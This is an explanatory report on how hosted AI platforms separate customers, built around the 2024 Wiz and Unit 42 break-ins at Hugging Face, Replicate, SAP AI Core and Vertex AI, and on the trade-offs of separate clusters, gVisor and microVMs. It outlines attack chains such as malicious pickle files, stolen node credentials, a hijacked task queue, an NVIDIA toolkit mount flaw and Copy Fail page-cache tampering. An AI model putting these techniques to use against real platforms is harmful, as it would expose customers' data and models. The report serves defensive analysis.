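# How hosted AI platforms changed tenant separation after the 2024 security disclosures

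## What hosted AI platforms share, and what researchers broke in 2024

A hosted AI platform stores, trains or runs customers' machine-learning models on the provider's machines. Models need powerful graphics processors, which many organisations rent through such a platform instead of buying. The best-known platform is Hugging Face, a public library of models that also runs them on request. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of a common model file format, reports 2.7 million models there in April 2026. Replicate, which has since joined the network company Cloudflare, sells a similar service. Other platforms include SAP AI Core, from the German business-software company SAP, and Google's Vertex AI, which Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* now list as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

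Each customer of a shared service is a tenant. Tenant separation is the set of barriers that keep one tenant's code from reaching another's data, models or results. In 2024 two groups of security researchers published tests of those barriers. The cloud security company Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, broke into Vertex AI. They started by uploading a model or submitting a training job, as any customer may.

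### Why loading a model can run a stranger's code

A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. To use the model, a program has to turn the file back into objects in memory. Pickle is a common Python format for storing such objects. Along with the numbers, a pickle file contains a sequence of small instructions for rebuilding the original object, which the loading program carries out in order. *PickleFuzzer* explains that anyone who controls those instructions can make the loader run arbitrary code. In an ordinary file, the instructions essentially create a table and fill it with values, but an attacker can add one that starts a program. That program runs during loading, before the model produces any output. Python's own documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

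Safer formats exist, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in about 45% of them. About 21% of the models were available only as pickle. When Wiz tested the platform, Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and put warnings on the dangerous ones but still ran them because much of its community depended on the format.

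Banning pickle would not have kept customers' code off these platforms, because running that code is the service they sell. Replicate accepts whole software packages from its customers. Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small AI applications, accepts instructions for building one. SAP AI Core and Vertex AI run training jobs, which are programs that the customer writes. AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, Amazon's guidance for operators of shared clusters, says that operators should assume self-service tenants run untrusted code. Security then depends on what that code can reach.

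### One request, from upload to answer

All four platforms ran customers' code on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. That has not changed much. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a security study of three platforms for AI applications, including Hugging Face, found that all three used Kubernetes. The details differ by provider, but a request on a platform built like Replicate's takes roughly this route.

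The customer first packages the model and the software it needs into an image, a frozen set of files from which the platform can start a program. Replicate's customers do this with a tool called Cog, which also adds a small web server. On Hugging Face Spaces, the customer sends only the build instructions and the platform builds the image, so the customer's instructions already run on the provider's machines at this stage. The finished image goes into a registry, a store from which the platform later fetches it. One registry can hold many customers' images, which makes it a shared component, meaning anything that serves many tenants and can connect them even when their workloads run separately. Queues, log stores and access brokers are also shared components.

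To run the model, Kubernetes starts the image as a container, a packaged process with its own view of files and network. A container uses the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on, so all customers with containers on that machine share the kernel. The kernel is the core program through which all other software reaches memory, disk and network. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design paper on securing AI agents, draws the usual conclusion that one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape a container.

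Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network. Often one container in a pod belongs to the customer and another to the provider. The provider's container might collect work for the model or filter its traffic. The customer's code then shares a network with a program that has access to the provider's internal systems. Development teams often do not know that containers in a pod share a network, according to *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz's account of its Replicate research.

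A pod runs on a machine called a node, and a set of nodes under common management is a cluster. Kubernetes' guide to sharing clusters, *Multi-tenancy*, divides a cluster into worker nodes, which run tenants' pods, and a control plane, which runs the Kubernetes software itself. Tenants in one cluster share the control plane, and their pods may share nodes too. Cloud machines also have a metadata service, an address inside the machine that provides the machine's identity and credentials to anything that can query it. A pod that can reach this address can use the node's credentials to act as the node, with permissions that no single customer should have.

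*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a conference talk by two Wiz researchers, includes a diagram of how Replicate handles a user's prompt. The prompt enters a central task queue and goes from there to one of many customers' models, and the prediction goes back to the user. The queue runs on Redis, an in-memory database. Each entry holds the prompt, a model identifier, some information about the user and an address to notify when the prediction changes status. Because many customers share the queue, their prompts and results all pass through it, even when their models run in different pods on different nodes. The log stores and file shares where the platform keeps what a job leaves behind can also hold data from several customers.

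*Your Space is My Zone* found that different users of one customer's application could share a container, its logs and its temporary files. This is a weakness in the separation between a single tenant's own users. Between applications, the study found none of the known Kubernetes faults it looked for.

### The four disclosures

These cases involve two kinds of failure, which news coverage tends to conflate. In the first, code uploaded by one customer reaches another customer's data. In the second, an employee with a narrow permission, or a malicious model that an employee has imported, gains access to everything the company keeps in its own project. The second kind can be ruinous for the company, but it does not breach the separation between tenants.

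#### Hugging Face

Wiz entered by two routes. In the first, the team added malicious pickle instructions to a copy of GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, and uploaded it as a private model. When they asked the platform for a prediction, their code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. From the pod, they could query the node's metadata service and obtain the node's identity, which broke the boundary between pod and node. They used that identity to list every pod in the cluster and obtain secrets that let them move further inside it. Wiz describes the open metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default.

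The other route went through Spaces. Finished applications ran in a restrictive, well-isolated environment, so the researchers ran their code during the build step, which happened elsewhere. From there they could read and overwrite every image in an internal registry that also served other customers. An attacker with that access could have replaced another customer's application with an altered version.

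Both routes count as crossing between customers, though the evidence is more direct for the registry. For the model route, the main write-up shows stolen secrets, but what an attacker could have reached with them is an inference. Wiz's incident database makes the stronger claim that the team gained access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. Hugging Face acknowledged shortcomings in its "sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all the issues.

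#### Replicate

The researchers got in through a custom container. Its pod had no special privileges on the node and no Kubernetes account for accessing the control plane. But the container shared the pod's network with another container, which had an open, unencrypted connection to the Redis queue. New connections to the queue required a password that the researchers did not have, so they inserted their own traffic into the existing connection.

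That gave them access to the queue and, through it, to the prompts and results of Replicate's customers. To avoid touching other customers' data, they targeted a request from a second account of their own. They redirected its notifications to a server they controlled, received both the prompt and the prediction, and showed that they could alter the prediction. Wiz adds that an attacker could have queried customers' private models. The attack crossed between customers, and the boundary that failed was inside the pod. Wiz researchers later reached the same queue by a different path.

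#### SAP AI Core

Wiz could run code on SAP AI Core by submitting a training job, as customers routinely do. Kovacs noted in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that basic customer permissions were enough for the attack. A proxy beside each job blocked nearly all internal network traffic, and an automatic check on new pods rejected dangerous settings, such as running as the root user. But the check missed two settings. One let the job read the proxy's configuration and an access token, and the other let it run under the proxy's own user ID, which was exempt from the network rules.

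Past the proxy, the internal network had few locks. Wiz's *SAPwned* lists what the team found:

- a log server whose configuration page exposed cloud keys, which opened a store of logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods;
- six file shares, open without a password, some of them with code and training data in folders sorted by customer;
- an old deployment server, also without a password, which gave up credentials for SAP's image registry and let the team start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

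With those rights, an attacker could have entered other customers' pods and read the keys those customers had stored for their accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. The team tried this with its own account's keys and got them in plain text. This is the clearest case of access crossing from one customer to another, because the file shares already displayed different customers' folders side by side. Wiz argues that access controls on the internal services would have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That seems right for the services Wiz lists, since anyone who could reach them could use them.

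#### Google Vertex AI

Google runs a customer's jobs and deployed models in "tenant projects", separate accounts that it manages and dedicates to that customer's own project. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in this arrangement. In the first, a custom training job ran under a platform identity whose default permissions covered all the storage and database tables in the customer's project. A user allowed only to create such jobs could therefore read and export project data that their own permissions did not cover.

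The other flaw concerned deployed models. In Unit 42's scenario, a data scientist imports a poisoned model from a public repository and deploys it. In the test, the model ran under an identity with read-only access across the whole project, in more than one cluster. The researchers used it to copy every other model deployed there, including some from other teams at their company. They also copied adapters, the small files of extra weights that hold a customer's fine-tuning of a large language model, although Google's console offered no export for those models.

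Both flaws concern privileges inside a single customer's project. Unit 42 did not show access to another customer's data. It did download images from Google's internal repositories, which crossed the boundary between customer and provider, but it could not establish how much that exposed. The barrier between customers therefore held as far as anyone tested it, but one malicious import could still expose all of a company's models.

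### How much the findings prove

None of the four published attack chains depends on a flaw in the shared kernel, the standard concern about containers. Even at Hugging Face, where Wiz refers to container escape techniques, the steps it describes use the node's credentials. The researchers used identities with too many permissions and internal services open to anyone on the network. In an interview for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, argued more broadly that containers are prone to misconfiguration and too weak to serve as the barrier between tenants. The 2024 cases strongly support his point about misconfiguration but provide less evidence of how a carefully configured container would have fared.

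How much customer data the researchers saw is less clear. Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz told TechTarget that the team had "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts" across the three platforms. But the write-ups report that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP, and the Replicate test and the SAP key test both used the researchers' own accounts. "Accessed" probably means "could have opened", with the SAP file shares as a partial exception.

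### When each provider knew

SAP's case has the most complete record. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability on 16 February. Wiz bypassed that fix and reported again on 28 February. SAP finished fixing all the reported vulnerabilities on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz published the findings nine weeks later.

Replicate moved much faster. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fully mitigated it within 24 hours, according to the company's notice, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning. The public heard of it in May, when The Hacker News covered the research in *Replicate AI Service* (2024).

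Neither Wiz nor Hugging Face said when the issues were reported or fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* dates the research's publication to 4 April. Hugging Face said in a statement released with the research that it had resolved the issues. According to Wiz, a penetration test to confirm the fixes was still under way at that point.

Google's timeline is the least documented. Palo Alto Networks published *ModeLeak* (2024), its news release about the research, on 12 November, and SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* described both flaws as already fixed. Google Cloud's bulletins for Vertex AI have no entry between October 2023 and February 2026. A screenshot in Unit 42's write-up shows a model evaluation from 8 December 2023, so the research may have begun almost a year before it was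 published.

| Platform | Reported to provider | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No public date | By 4 April 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| Replicate | January 2024 | Within 24 hours | May 2024 |
| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024; again 28 February 2024 | First flaw 16 February 2024; all flaws 15 May 2024 | 17 July 2024 |
| Google Vertex AI | No public date | By 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2024 |

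## Giving each customer a separate cluster, machine or project

SAP AI Core's customers shared a Kubernetes cluster, so Wiz could access all of their pods once it had administrator rights there. A provider can reduce this risk by separating customers at one of four levels. The level determines what an attacker can reach after breaking out of a container.

### Four levels of separation

A namespace is a named compartment inside a Kubernetes cluster. It separates customers' pods, secrets and settings in Kubernetes' records and limits which accounts may read them. Customers in different namespaces can still share a node and its kernel, because a namespace does not control where pods run. For stronger separation, a provider can reserve whole nodes for each customer in a shared cluster. Giving each customer their own cluster adds a separate control plane. A separate cloud account, which Google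 calls a project, also has its own storage, networks and permissions.

| Each customer has their own | An attacker who escapes a container next reaches | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Other customers' containers on the same node, and the node's credentials | Few idle GPUs; pods start on machines already running |
| Node | The shared control plane, and any provider service that deals with the node | GPUs stand idle when the customer does; a new machine has to boot |
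| Cluster | Systems that serve many clusters, such as image registries and deployment tools | The same idle GPUs, plus a control plane per customer; a new cluster takes longer to start than a node |
| Cloud account or project | Whatever the provider's own identities can open from inside it | As for a cluster, plus permissions and networks to set up for each customer |

When each customer has a separate cluster, machine or project, an attacker who escapes a container still has to break through the next barrier. A sandbox around the container makes escape harder but does not change what the attacker can reach afterward.

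### What idle GPUs cost

Suppose that 100 customers each use a GPU 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, that a GPU costs $3 an hour, and that a machine takes five minutes to start. The number of GPUs in use then averages ten, with a standard deviation of three (the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9). A shared pool of 20 GPUs, which costs $60 an hour, meets demand more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each customer has a separate single-GPU machine, the provider needs 100 GPUs, which cost $300 an hour if they run continuously. Switching machines off between uses reduces that cost, but customers then wait five minutes for a machine to restart.

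| Arrangement | GPUs paid for, on average | Cost per hour of actual use | Wait for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 20 | $6 | Almost never |
| One each, always on | 100 | $30 | None |
| One each, switched off between uses, one session of 2.4 hours a day | About 10 | About $3.10 | Five minutes, once a day |
| One each, switched off between uses, one minute of work in every ten | 60 | $18 | Five minutes, every time |

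The daily session looks cheap because the calculation leaves out the cost of spare machines, which falls on the company renting them out. A provider that owns its GPUs has to pay for enough of them to cover peak demand. Dedicated machines are much less efficient for short bursts of work, because they spend five minutes starting for every minute of use.

The pool also has drawbacks. It has to load a customer's model before answering, unless the model is already in memory. Customers also tend to work at the same hours. If all use fell within the same eight hours of the day, the pool would need about 45 GPUs.

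Large servers often hold eight GPUs. If that is the smallest machine available, 100 dedicated machines contain 800 GPUs, even if there is only enough work to keep ten busy. The extra control planes add much less to the cost. At an assumed ten cents an hour each, 100 of them add $10 to an hourly GPU bill of $300.

Providers have therefore put a lot of engineering into sharing hardware. Cloudflare built Omni, which runs several models on one GPU with "lightweight process isolation" between them, partly to reduce the power idle GPUs use. Replicate packs pods tightly onto nodes to leave room for jobs that need four or eight GPUs, according to *Resource Allocation*, a technical comparison of Replicate with Cloudflare's own service, Workers AI. The document is unsigned and undated and addresses Cloudflare's engineers, so it is useful evidence but not an official statement.

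### A node each was not enough at Azure

Microsoft launched Azure Container Instances in July 2017 so that customers could run containers without managing servers. Practically anyone could upload code to it, so it had the same problem as the AI platforms, though it was not built for AI. Microsoft gave each customer their own node, but Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes how researchers in 2021 got from one customer's container to control of a whole cluster.

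The team escaped the container easily. Azure was starting containers with an October 2016 version of runC, the standard program for that job, and the team already had an exploit for a flaw in it made public in 2019. They gained root access, meaning full control, on the node and found no other customer's containers there. The cluster held about 100 customer pods on about 120 nodes, but the team's attempts to contact neighbouring nodes timed out, probably because of a firewall. Up to this point, the separation between customers worked as Microsoft had intended.

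The researchers reached other customers' containers through a service called the bridge. Azure lets customers run commands inside their own containers from outside, and the bridge passed these commands to the right node. It sent its own access token with each command, although the nodes did not require one. The researchers asked Azure to run a command in their container, then read the token from the request that arrived at the node they controlled. Anyone with that token could run commands in any pod in the cluster. The researchers used it to run commands on the API server, the part of the control plane that receives all instructions for the cluster, and so gained control of every customer's containers.

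After Microsoft stopped the bridge from sending the token, Unit 42 found another route through the same service. The bridge built its requests using the pod status field that gives the node's address. A node may update this field for its own pods, and nothing checked that it held a real address. Unit 42 filled it with a longer string that directed the command to the API server instead. Microsoft fixed this by having the bridge check the field. Unit 42 knew of no attacker who had used either route.

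Giving each customer more machines would not have helped, because every customer's node communicated with the same bridge. Giving each customer a separate cluster probably would have, because the stolen token worked only in the cluster that issued it. Azure already had some of this protection because it split customers among multiple clusters, which Unit 42 believed numbered a few dozen per region. Taking over one cluster therefore exposed roughly a hundred customer pods rather than the whole service.

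Separate clusters would have only partly protected SAP's customers. They would have blocked the step in which administrator rights gave access to other customers' pods and keys. But the file shares and the log store ran on Amazon's storage services, outside the cluster, so SAP would have had to divide those too. Wiz also criticizes the use of Kubernetes in managed services more broadly, because it connects the provider's own systems to customers' workloads through shared identities, machines and networks that only software separates.

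### What the four providers document

None of the four providers is known to have announced a move to per-customer clusters in response to the 2024 research. Some of the separation they describe is older than the research, and other changes came later for unrelated reasons.

#### Google

Google already separated customers by project. Unit 42 found that Vertex AI used three tenant projects for a single customer, one each for tuning models, custom jobs and deployed models. Some software images in Unit 42's write-up have version labels from November 2023, a year before publication, so this arrangement was not a response to the findings. Unit 42 mentions no change to the projects among Google's fixes.

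The research also shows that separate clusters add little protection when one identity can access several of them. The project for deployed models contained three clusters, and with the poisoned model's identity, an ordinary command was enough to obtain credentials for a cluster other than the model's own.

#### SAP

According to SAP's customer lesson *Is My Data Shared with Others?*, everything a customer runs in AI Core belongs to one tenant or to a resource group within a tenant. SAP says workloads run in sandboxes and cannot reach other tenants' resources. It says it enforces this "at the infrastructure and runtime level", which could describe either separate clusters or a shared cluster with strong isolation. The lesson is undated, so it cannot show what SAP changed after May 2024. Wiz's timeline of the repairs mentions fixes and replaced secrets but not new clusters.

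#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs customers' models on a shared service, HF Inference (formerly the serverless Inference API), or on a paid alternative, Inference Endpoints. Inference Endpoints has been on sale since 2022, so it also predates Wiz's research. According to Hugging Face's *About Inference Endpoints*, each endpoint is a container holding the customer's chosen model and the software to run it. Hugging Face starts, stops and scales the container, down to zero if the customer wishes.

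Hugging Face calls its Inference Endpoints product "dedicated", but it is unclear exactly what the customer has to themselves. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* lists three security levels. A public endpoint accepts requests from anyone, a protected one requires a Hugging Face token, and a private one can be reached only over a private link from the customer's cloud account. These levels govern who may send requests to the model, not whether its container shares a node or cluster with another customer's. Customers cannot check this themselves because, according to Hugging Face's *FAQs*, they have no access to the underlying machine. The dedicated and shared products may also have more in common than their names suggest, since the help page *Inference Providers* describes the shared service as "powered by Inference Endpoints under the hood".

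Hugging Face said in its 2024 statement that it had needed to "significantly segment" the areas where models run and improve their security. This is the closest any of the four came to announcing greater separation, but the company did not say whether the segments were networks, clusters or accounts. It listed the change among its measures against pickle files in general, so some of the work may have come before Wiz's findings.

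The same statement mentions that Hugging Face ran multiple clusters across several regions and cloud providers. Dividing clusters this way does not separate customers from one another, and it did not contain the intruder of July 2026, who used stolen credentials to move into several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists rebuilt nodes, replaced credentials and stricter checks on new pods among the repairs, but not a separate cluster for each customer.

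A larger change came from the product side in January 2025, when Hugging Face began sending requests for many models to outside firms (*Welcome to Inference Providers on the Hub*, 2025). The company said it wanted to focus more on storing and sharing models and datasets. Its documentation, *Inference Providers*, also cites a wider choice of models, better performance and greater reliability, but neither source gives security as a reason.

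The change narrowed what runs on Hugging Face's own shared machines. According to Hugging Face's *HF Inference*, the shared service has focused since July 2025 mostly on work that needs no GPU, such as classifying text, and on small older language models. A user in the forum thread *HF Inference API Error on Image Classification Models* found that image models that had recently worked were now "no longer supported", and another participant reproduced the error. The limit is not absolute, since the documentation still includes sample code for generating images through the service.

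Allowing fewer kinds of model on shared machines probably reduces the chances for a malicious one to run there. But Hugging Face restricts models by size and purpose, not by whether their files are safe. It gives GPT-2, the model Wiz used to carry its malicious code, as one of two examples of small models the service still runs. Hugging Face has not documented whether the service would still load a customer's private, altered copy. For models that moved to outside firms, the separation between customers now depends on those firms, which at launch were Replicate and three others.

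#### Replicate

Replicate's *Deployments* offers customers private endpoints, a choice of GPU, and machines that can stay on or shut down when idle. "Dedicated" here means only that the web address is reserved for one customer, who may or may not share the machine with others.

*Resource Allocation* states more specifically that each deployment, or each version of a model, has its own pods and sole use of their GPUs, but that there are "no separate namespaces" between customers. Replicate protects a private model by checking the customer's permission before the request enters the queue. In its price list, "dedicated" means that the customer pays for reserved time. If the document is accurate, Replicate's infrastructure provides less separation than even giving each customer a namespace would.

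Replicate's machines are now changing for a different reason: the company joined Cloudflare in November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) told Replicate's customers at the time that their existing connections would keep working and that performance and reliability would improve. By April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it was moving Replicate's hosted models onto its own infrastructure. It also reported that most of its traffic came from "dedicated instances" running large customers' own models. A way for any customer to upload a model was still in testing.

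Cloudflare did not explain what a dedicated instance is. According to *Resource Allocation*, customers of Workers AI normally share the same running copies of a model, and models restricted to certain accounts run on the same pool of GPUs as public ones. The move could therefore give Replicate's customers more or less separation, depending on which arrangement their models use.

Baseten, another company that hosts models, is more explicit. It sells a single-tenant option at custom prices and states that no other customer's workloads run on that infrastructure. According to its documentation, requests still go through a shared control plane that verifies who sent them.

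## Running models inside gVisor or microVM sandboxes

A sandbox puts another layer of software between a customer's code and the kernel that customers share. Companies that run untrusted code mostly choose between gVisor and microVMs. gVisor, an open-source program that began at Google, acts as a kernel for the containers inside it. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### One system call, three routes

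A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as a model server's request to open its file of weights.

When a server in an ordinary container opens a file, the processor switches from the server's code straight into the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the file in the container's own view of the disk, checks permissions and returns a handle. A filter called seccomp can refuse some system calls before the kernel carries them out. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of the several hundred calls that Linux offers, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run AI-written code. Every call that passes the filter makes the host's kernel process input that the customer chose.

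Under gVisor, the call goes to a program called the Sentry, which has its own version of Linux's file, process, memory and network functions, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. The Sentry looks up the file and prepares the answer, but it still has to call the host kernel to read the actual disk. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the calls it makes to the host as a smaller, safer set, and a seccomp filter on the host checks each one. Perot (2024) explains in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* that this second layer limits what an attacker can do to the host after taking over gVisor.

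In a microVM, the call goes to a guest kernel that serves only that machine. If the file is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel sends a request to a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates this disk and fetches the data through the host kernel. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon developed, emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. The processor keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, manages that separation.

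| Setup | Where the flaw is | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | Root on the node, and with it every container there |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Control of the gVisor process, still behind the host's filter |
| gVisor | Host kernel | Nothing, unless the Sentry's few calls can trigger the flaw |
| MicroVM | Guest kernel | Root in the attacker's own virtual machine |
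| MicroVM | Virtual machine monitor | A process on the host, with whatever privileges the provider left it |
| MicroVM | KVM | Possibly root on the host, and with it every virtual machine there |

Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, despite their stronger reputation, because their security depends heavily on the monitor and its device code. KVM can also have flaws, such as Januscape, which researchers disclosed in July 2026 after it had been there for 16 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the flaw lets an attacker run code as root on the host and take over all its guests. The attacker needs root inside the virtual machine, which any customer who rents one normally has. The host must also offer nested virtualisation, the ability to run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Few AI workloads need this,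 so a host could withhold it with little disruption. Ubuntu noted that the public exploit only crashed the host, although some reports claimed a full exploit existed. Google Cloud patched its running machines and saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

gVisor's record against kernel flaws is easier to follow, because Google's bulletins for its Kubernetes service, GKE, note each time whether GKE Sandbox, the service's gVisor option, was affected. Between 30 April and 14 May 2026, Google Cloud's *GKE* (2026) listed six Linux kernel flaws in five bulletins. All six affected at least some ordinary clusters, and none affected containers in GKE Sandbox. Google has an interest in gVisor looking good, but anyone with a cluster could check these statements.

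In June, Google reported five flaws in containerd, the program that prepares and starts containers on each node. One of them copied labels from an image into the container's settings without checking them, which could lead to a command running on the host. gVisor offered no protection because containerd processes those labels before starting the sandbox. Google rated the flaws "High" rather than "Critical" because an attacker needs permission to create pods. That requirement gives less protection to an AI platform that accepts customers' images, since the platform creates the pod for the customer and the crafted labels come with the image.

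A sandbox helps little if an attacker doesn't need to escape it. The gVisor project notes that an attacker can instead exploit a vulnerable service that the container can reach over the network. SAP's file shares, which were accessible without a password in 2024, would have been just as accessible to a training job inside gVisor.

### Speed and memory

gVisor's overhead depends on how often a program makes system calls. Anthropic puts it at roughly zero for pure computation and about double the time for simple calls. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Suppose a Python program opens 5,000 small files as it starts, at 10 microseconds each. In an ordinary container that takes a twentieth of a second. At the two ends of Anthropic's range it takes half a second or ten seconds. A model server that opens a few large files and then computes for hours would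 hardly be affected. gVisor also lists reduced compatibility among its costs, because some programs rely on Linux features that it does not reproduce.

A microVM runs ordinary system calls at close to normal speed because a real Linux kernel handles them, but it takes time to boot and uses extra memory. By the same guide's figures, Firecracker can boot a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of overhead, so a thousand machines would add under 5 GiB, excluding the memory the guests themselves use. A guest kernel tends to keep memory after its programs have finished with it, whereas gVisor returns it to the host as a container would. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that hosts can therefore fit "orders of magnitude" more sandboxes on a node. This is advertising, and the page gives no benchmark for it, but returning unused memory does make room for more sandboxes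 when workloads are idle most of the time.

SecurityBrief UK reported an example from Google in which a service on Cloud Run, Google's container platform, started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. That delay matters far more to an AI agent that runs hundreds of short scripts than to a hosted model, which may take minutes to load its weights onto a GPU.

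### The GPU driver sits in the host kernel

Both designs keep customers' code away from the host kernel. A GPU complicates this because its driver, the software that controls it, normally runs inside that kernel. Programs use the GPU by opening special device files and sending commands through them to the driver. NVIDIA's driver is large, and the commands can be intricate. Blocking these commands would protect the kernel but make the sandbox useless for most AI work.

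gVisor forwards them. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document, proposes replacing the driver's device files inside the sandbox with gVisor's own versions, which relay commands to the real driver on the host. The document lists extra isolation between GPU workloads, beyond what the driver and hardware already provide, as a non-goal. When the feature was new, gVisor (2023) reported that it worked only with particular driver versions and that the team had tested only some programs, on four models of NVIDIA GPU. Support has grown since, and the project now describes performance as near-native.

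The sandbox therefore deliberately allows some access to the host's NVIDIA driver. gVisor still handles files, processes and networking, so sandboxed code can't reach flaws like those in Google's spring bulletins. But it may be able to reach flaws in the driver, and a successful attack there would compromise the host kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor does not mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities.

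The alternative is to give a virtual machine the whole GPU. Linux's VFIO feature assigns a physical device directly to one virtual machine. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes a setup in which the host's driver gives up the card and the sandboxed workload operates the hardware itself. The NVIDIA driver then runs in the guest kernel, so an attacker who breaks it gains control of a kernel that no other tenant uses. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker would need a flaw in KVM, the virtual machine monitor or the GPU hardware.

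The provider gives up GPU sharing to get that protection. Docker requires a GPU that nothing else is using and still labels the feature experimental. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a setup for Kata, which runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. NVIDIA's software assigns every GPU on the node to this use, so the node cannot also run ordinary GPU containers. The provider can still move a GPU to another customer's machine when the first one stops, which costs less than reserving a machine permanently, but each move requires booting a machine and loading the model again.

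gVisor can in theory let sandboxes share a GPU, since the host's driver can serve several at once, but a provider may not support this. GKE Sandbox, for example, does not support GPU time-sharing, in which several containers take turns on one card. Google's documentation also lists no option for GPUs in microVMs. A GKE customer who wants both a sandbox and a GPU is therefore limited to gVisor with one container per GPU.

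### Two flaws in NVIDIA's container software

A container needs the right driver libraries inside it before it can use a GPU. On most AI platforms, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit puts them there, running on the host while the container starts. Ben-Sasson and Riancho targeted the toolkit because GPUs were the one thing all AI providers had in common. They found a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that gave a container access to the host's entire file system.

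The toolkit looked for library files in one folder of the customer's image and mounted them in another, which made them appear there. It checked all the paths before mounting any files, to confirm that none led outside the container. The researchers built an image in which the first mount changed a folder that a later path ran through. That path then followed a link out of the container to the top of the host's disk. Because the toolkit had already approved the path, it mounted the host's files inside the container.

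The attack required a toolkit older than version 1.16.2, which contains the fix, and a provider that let customers choose the image. Many AI hosting providers fit this description. The attack did not require a password or a mistake in the provider's settings. The researchers used the flaw on Replicate, where they again reached the customers' task queue, and on Paperspace, a GPU cloud owned by the hosting company DigitalOcean. On Paperspace, they found Kubernetes credentials in the node's files that let them list more than 700 nodes. Their diagram of the attack shows customers' models, source code and secrets as accessible.

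The talk ended by naming a second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz called NVIDIAScape. According to vCluster's *NVIDIAScape*, this attack also depends on running a malicious image with altered build instructions. vCluster sells a product that it says blocks the attack, but its description of who is exposed follows from how the attack works. A company that runs only its own images has much less to fear than one that runs images from anyone.

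Ben-Sasson and Riancho concluded that containers "should not be a sole security barrier", since both misconfigurations and logic errors can break them. The toolkit flaw supports this conclusion better than the four attacks of 2024 do. Those attacks relied mostly on misconfiguration, whereas the flaw could have let an attacker take over the node even if the provider had configured its containers carefully.

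The researchers recommend virtual machines or gVisor. Virtual machines clearly help if the toolkit runs inside the guest, because a container that escapes through the toolkit reaches only the guest's disk. The benefit of gVisor is less certain. The toolkit does its mounting while the container is being prepared, much as containerd did in the flaws of June 2026, so a sandbox that has not yet started cannot stop it. Whether gVisor would have contained this attack depends on how a provider connects it to the toolkit, and the researchers reported no test of that.

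### How hosts handled Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that put shared-kernel hosts at risk. The disclosure page, *Copy Fail*, included a 732-byte script that gave root access on essentially every mainstream Linux distribution since 2017. Theori's AI code scanner, Xint Code, found the flaw after about an hour of scanning.

The flaw concerns the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of recently read files. An unprivileged program opens a file that it can read but not change, then passes the cached copy to one of the kernel's encryption functions, which mistakenly writes four bytes past the end of its output. The attacker controls the position and value of those bytes. By repeating this, the attacker can rewrite the cached copy of `su`, a standard program that always runs as root, and then start it. The file on disk never changes, so inspecting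 the disk later won't reveal the tampering.

All containers on a node share one page cache, so an attacker who alters a cached file can affect another customer's container without reaching the host. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) confirmed this on a live service. Daytona runs AI agents' code in containers hardened with Sysbox, and many customers share a kernel. Its engineers found that code in one sandbox could alter cached files visible to other customers on the same machine, but they did not see a sandbox escape to the host. Daytona fixed all its machines within 12 hours and replaced their credentials. It blocked new sign-ups in the meantime so that nobody could open an account just to exploit the flaw. It found no sign of an attack in its logs.

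E2B sells a similar service on Firecracker. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026) gives two reasons: each sandbox has its own kernel and page cache, and E2B had never included the faulty module in those kernels. Srnka, E2B's head of engineering, was writing partly to win customers from container-based rivals. But Kemerer and Sarvepalli, of the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, reached the same conclusion about virtual machines in general, finding that the flaw alone does not let an attacker get from guest to host. Google reported in its bulletin that ordinary GKE clusters were vulnerable but containers in GKE Sandbox, which uses gVisor, were not. It advised customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common".

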